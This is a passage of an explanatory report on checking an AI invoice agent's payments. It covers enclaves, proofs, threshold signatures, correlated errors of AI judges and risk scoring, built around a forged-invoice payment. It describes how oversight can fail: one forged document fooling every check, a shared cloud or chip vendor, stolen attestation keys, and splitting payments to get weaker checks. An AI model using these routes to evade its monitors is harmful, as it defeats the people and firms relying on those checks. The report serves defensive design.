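- A proof takes more than 1,200 seconds in their comparison. Their formula adds 1% of that to the average delay, which is 12 seconds.
- A proof costs about $45, so 1% of it is $0.45, more than six times the reported total.
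- Checking a proof on the blockchain takes 350,000 units of computation and costs $45, while checking a signature takes 40,000 units and costs $0.02. At the same price per unit, the signature check would cost about $5.

Their algorithm might explain the first two discrepancies. It groups results into batches, selects 1% of the batches and checks one result in each. This takes much less work than checking 1% of all results, but it catches far fewer bad ones. With 100 results in a batch, each result has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being checked. If there were no other checks, the deposit needed to deter a $4,800 theft would rise from about $475,000 to $48 million.

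The system therefore depends mainly on challengers, who may not be able to check the results. To protect privacy, the user encrypts the query so that only the enclave can read it, which means an outside challenger can't re-run the model on it. The firm could challenge the results of its own queries, but then it has to run the model itself or pay somebody else to do it.

The design also doesn't remove the trade-off, because the fast result relies on the hardware and the stronger guarantee comes only after the dispute period or a proof. Chan and colleagues suggest requiring a proof every time for something like a $1,000 automated trade. By that standard, payment 7 would always need one, and the firm would lose most of the benefit of the enclave's speed.

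### Combinations for the invoice agent

A much simpler combination is to compare the operator's log with the bank's receipts. This works well as long as the two companies don't collude, but it doesn't confirm the operator's account of the agent's reasoning.

To stop payment 7 in advance, the firm could combine a threshold signature with a certificate for the rule. Suppose an outside company and the operator each hold one share of the payment key, and the bank accepts only payments signed with both:

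1. The operator's software prepares the payment and a proof that the account is on the firm's committed supplier list.
2. The outside company checks the proof.
3. If the proof is valid, the company adds its part of the signature.
4. The bank checks the finished signature as usual.

There is no valid proof for account 9042, so the outside company would refuse to sign. A certificate on its own works only if the bank insists on one, but here the bank must only agree to accept the key and doesn't need to know that certificates exist. The outside company never sees the supplier list. If the firm held the other share itself, it could look up the account in its own list and wouldn't need the proof.

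### What a second check adds

Combining checks helps most when they fail for different reasons. Suppose two checks each miss 10% of false records, and the firm investigates whenever either one flags a record. If their failures are independent, together they miss 1% of false records (0.1 × 0.1). If they always miss the same records, together they still miss 10%.

Most real cases are somewhere in between. If each check misses a share *m* of false records, and the correlation between their failures is *r*, the share that both miss is

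*m*² + *r* × *m* × (1 − *m*).

Studies of AI judges suggest realistic values for *r*. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.206 between the errors of ten judges, which would raise the 1% to about 2.9%. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a correlation of 0.391, which would raise it to 4.5%. All nine judges were wrong together on 5.1% of the items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item in total. Neither study tested forged invoices, so the 2.9% and 4.5% figures are only illustrations.

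Choosing different or better judges doesn't solve this. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that judges still shared errors when they differed in model family or instructions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated between models from the same developer, but also between more accurate models. A majority vote can also be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models voting together answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%.

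A second check also causes more false alarms. If each check wrongly flags 5% of good payments, the two together could flag almost 10%, or about one a day for the invoice agent. The firm could investigate only when both checks flag a payment, but then it would miss up to 20% of false records instead of 10%.

### What can defeat several checks at once

Virani calculates the same effect for an enclave backed by challengers. With three independent challengers, each online 99% of the time, the chance that all three are offline is one in a million. If the chance of a broken enclave is 1%, a false result would get through once in 100 million attempts. But if an attacker who breaks the enclave can also silence the challengers, the chance of a false result getting through rises to 1%. Virani recommends using the 1% figure unless a broken enclave and silent challengers are very unlikely to coincide.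 The firm should use it too, because an operator that owns the machine can choose when to attack.

Several things could plausibly defeat more than one of the firm's checks:

- One cloud provider. If the enclave, the gateway and the witnesses all run in the same company's data centres, a dishonest administrator there might be able to interfere with all of them. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to AMD's enclaves, notes that the company that houses a server usually also runs its hypervisor.
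- One chip maker. The TEE.fail researchers found that attestation for both of Intel's enclave types depends on the same Intel-signed program. With a key stolen from it, they could also present another computer's NVIDIA attestation as their own. Chips from two vendors are therefore not always two independent checks.
- One AI judge. The gateway, the validators and the firm's auditor may all use the same model to examine invoices.
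- One source of input data. The agent, the enclave and a committee of validators may all read the same forged invoice.

The last of these seems the most important for the firm, because it requires no technical skill and more cryptography doesn't help. If a forged document defeats every check in 5% of cases, the combined miss rate can't fall below 5%, however many checks the firm adds. Phoning the supplier would probably catch more forgeries than adding a second committee.

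### Choosing by suspect

The best choice depends on whom the firm suspects and whether it can undo the action.

| Suspect | The action can be undone | The action can't be undone |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Operator's log and receipts, stored where the agent can't reach them | Gateway that holds the credentials and applies the rules |
| Operator | Operator's log compared with the bank's receipts or statement | The firm's own signature on every payment |
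| Receiver | The agent's signed requests and notarised copies of the bank's replies | A limit on how much money the firm keeps at that bank |
| Outsider | Log that preserves the original documents | Confirmation from the supplier before the first payment to a new account |

If only the agent is distrusted, the operator's own tools are cheap and good enough. Most companies that run their own agents are in this position, so they can reasonably put off adopting enclaves and proofs.

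A dishonest bank is harder to deal with. Its receipts are useful mainly if it later contradicts them, and no record can stop a bank from moving money it already holds.

The outsider could also be an intruder who has stolen the operator's credentials. A threshold signature helps here because the intruder would have to break into two companies.

### Actions that can't be undone

If the bank can reverse a transfer, finding the mistake the next day may be enough, and the firm can save expensive checks for disputed payments. If it can't, perfect evidence will help the firm in court but won't bring back the $4,800. The firm then has to check every payment before sending it, which delays each one.

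Virani proposes choosing the check for each request with a risk score:

*R* = 0.41*V* + 0.29*A* + 0.30*D*,

where *V* is the money at stake, *A* the risk of an attack and *D* the sensitivity of the data, each between 0 and 1. Below 0.30 an enclave is enough, from 0.30 the system adds challengers, and from 0.70 it adds a proof. Virani reports that this cuts blockchain fees by 61% compared with proving everything. The paper's own cost formula gives a saving of about half.

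Matching the check to the risk is sensible, but these weights would suit the firm poorly. If $100,000 counts as the maximum value, payment 7 adds 0.02 to the score. A $100,000 payment adds 0.41, so it would get a proof only if the other risks were also high. An operator could also split a large payment into small ones to get weaker checks, which Virani acknowledges is hard to prevent. The score has no separate term for whether anyone can undo the action. The firm should probably give reversibility more weight than the amount, since a reversible $20,000 transfer may be less dangerous than an irreversible $4,800 one.

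The firm can also make some actions reversible. A backup lets it restore files the agent deletes, and a short delay before sending lets it stop an email. It could also ask the bank to hold transfers to any account the agent has never paid. If the other 11 payments went to familiar accounts, they would go out immediately, and only payment 7 would wait while somebody phoned the supplier.
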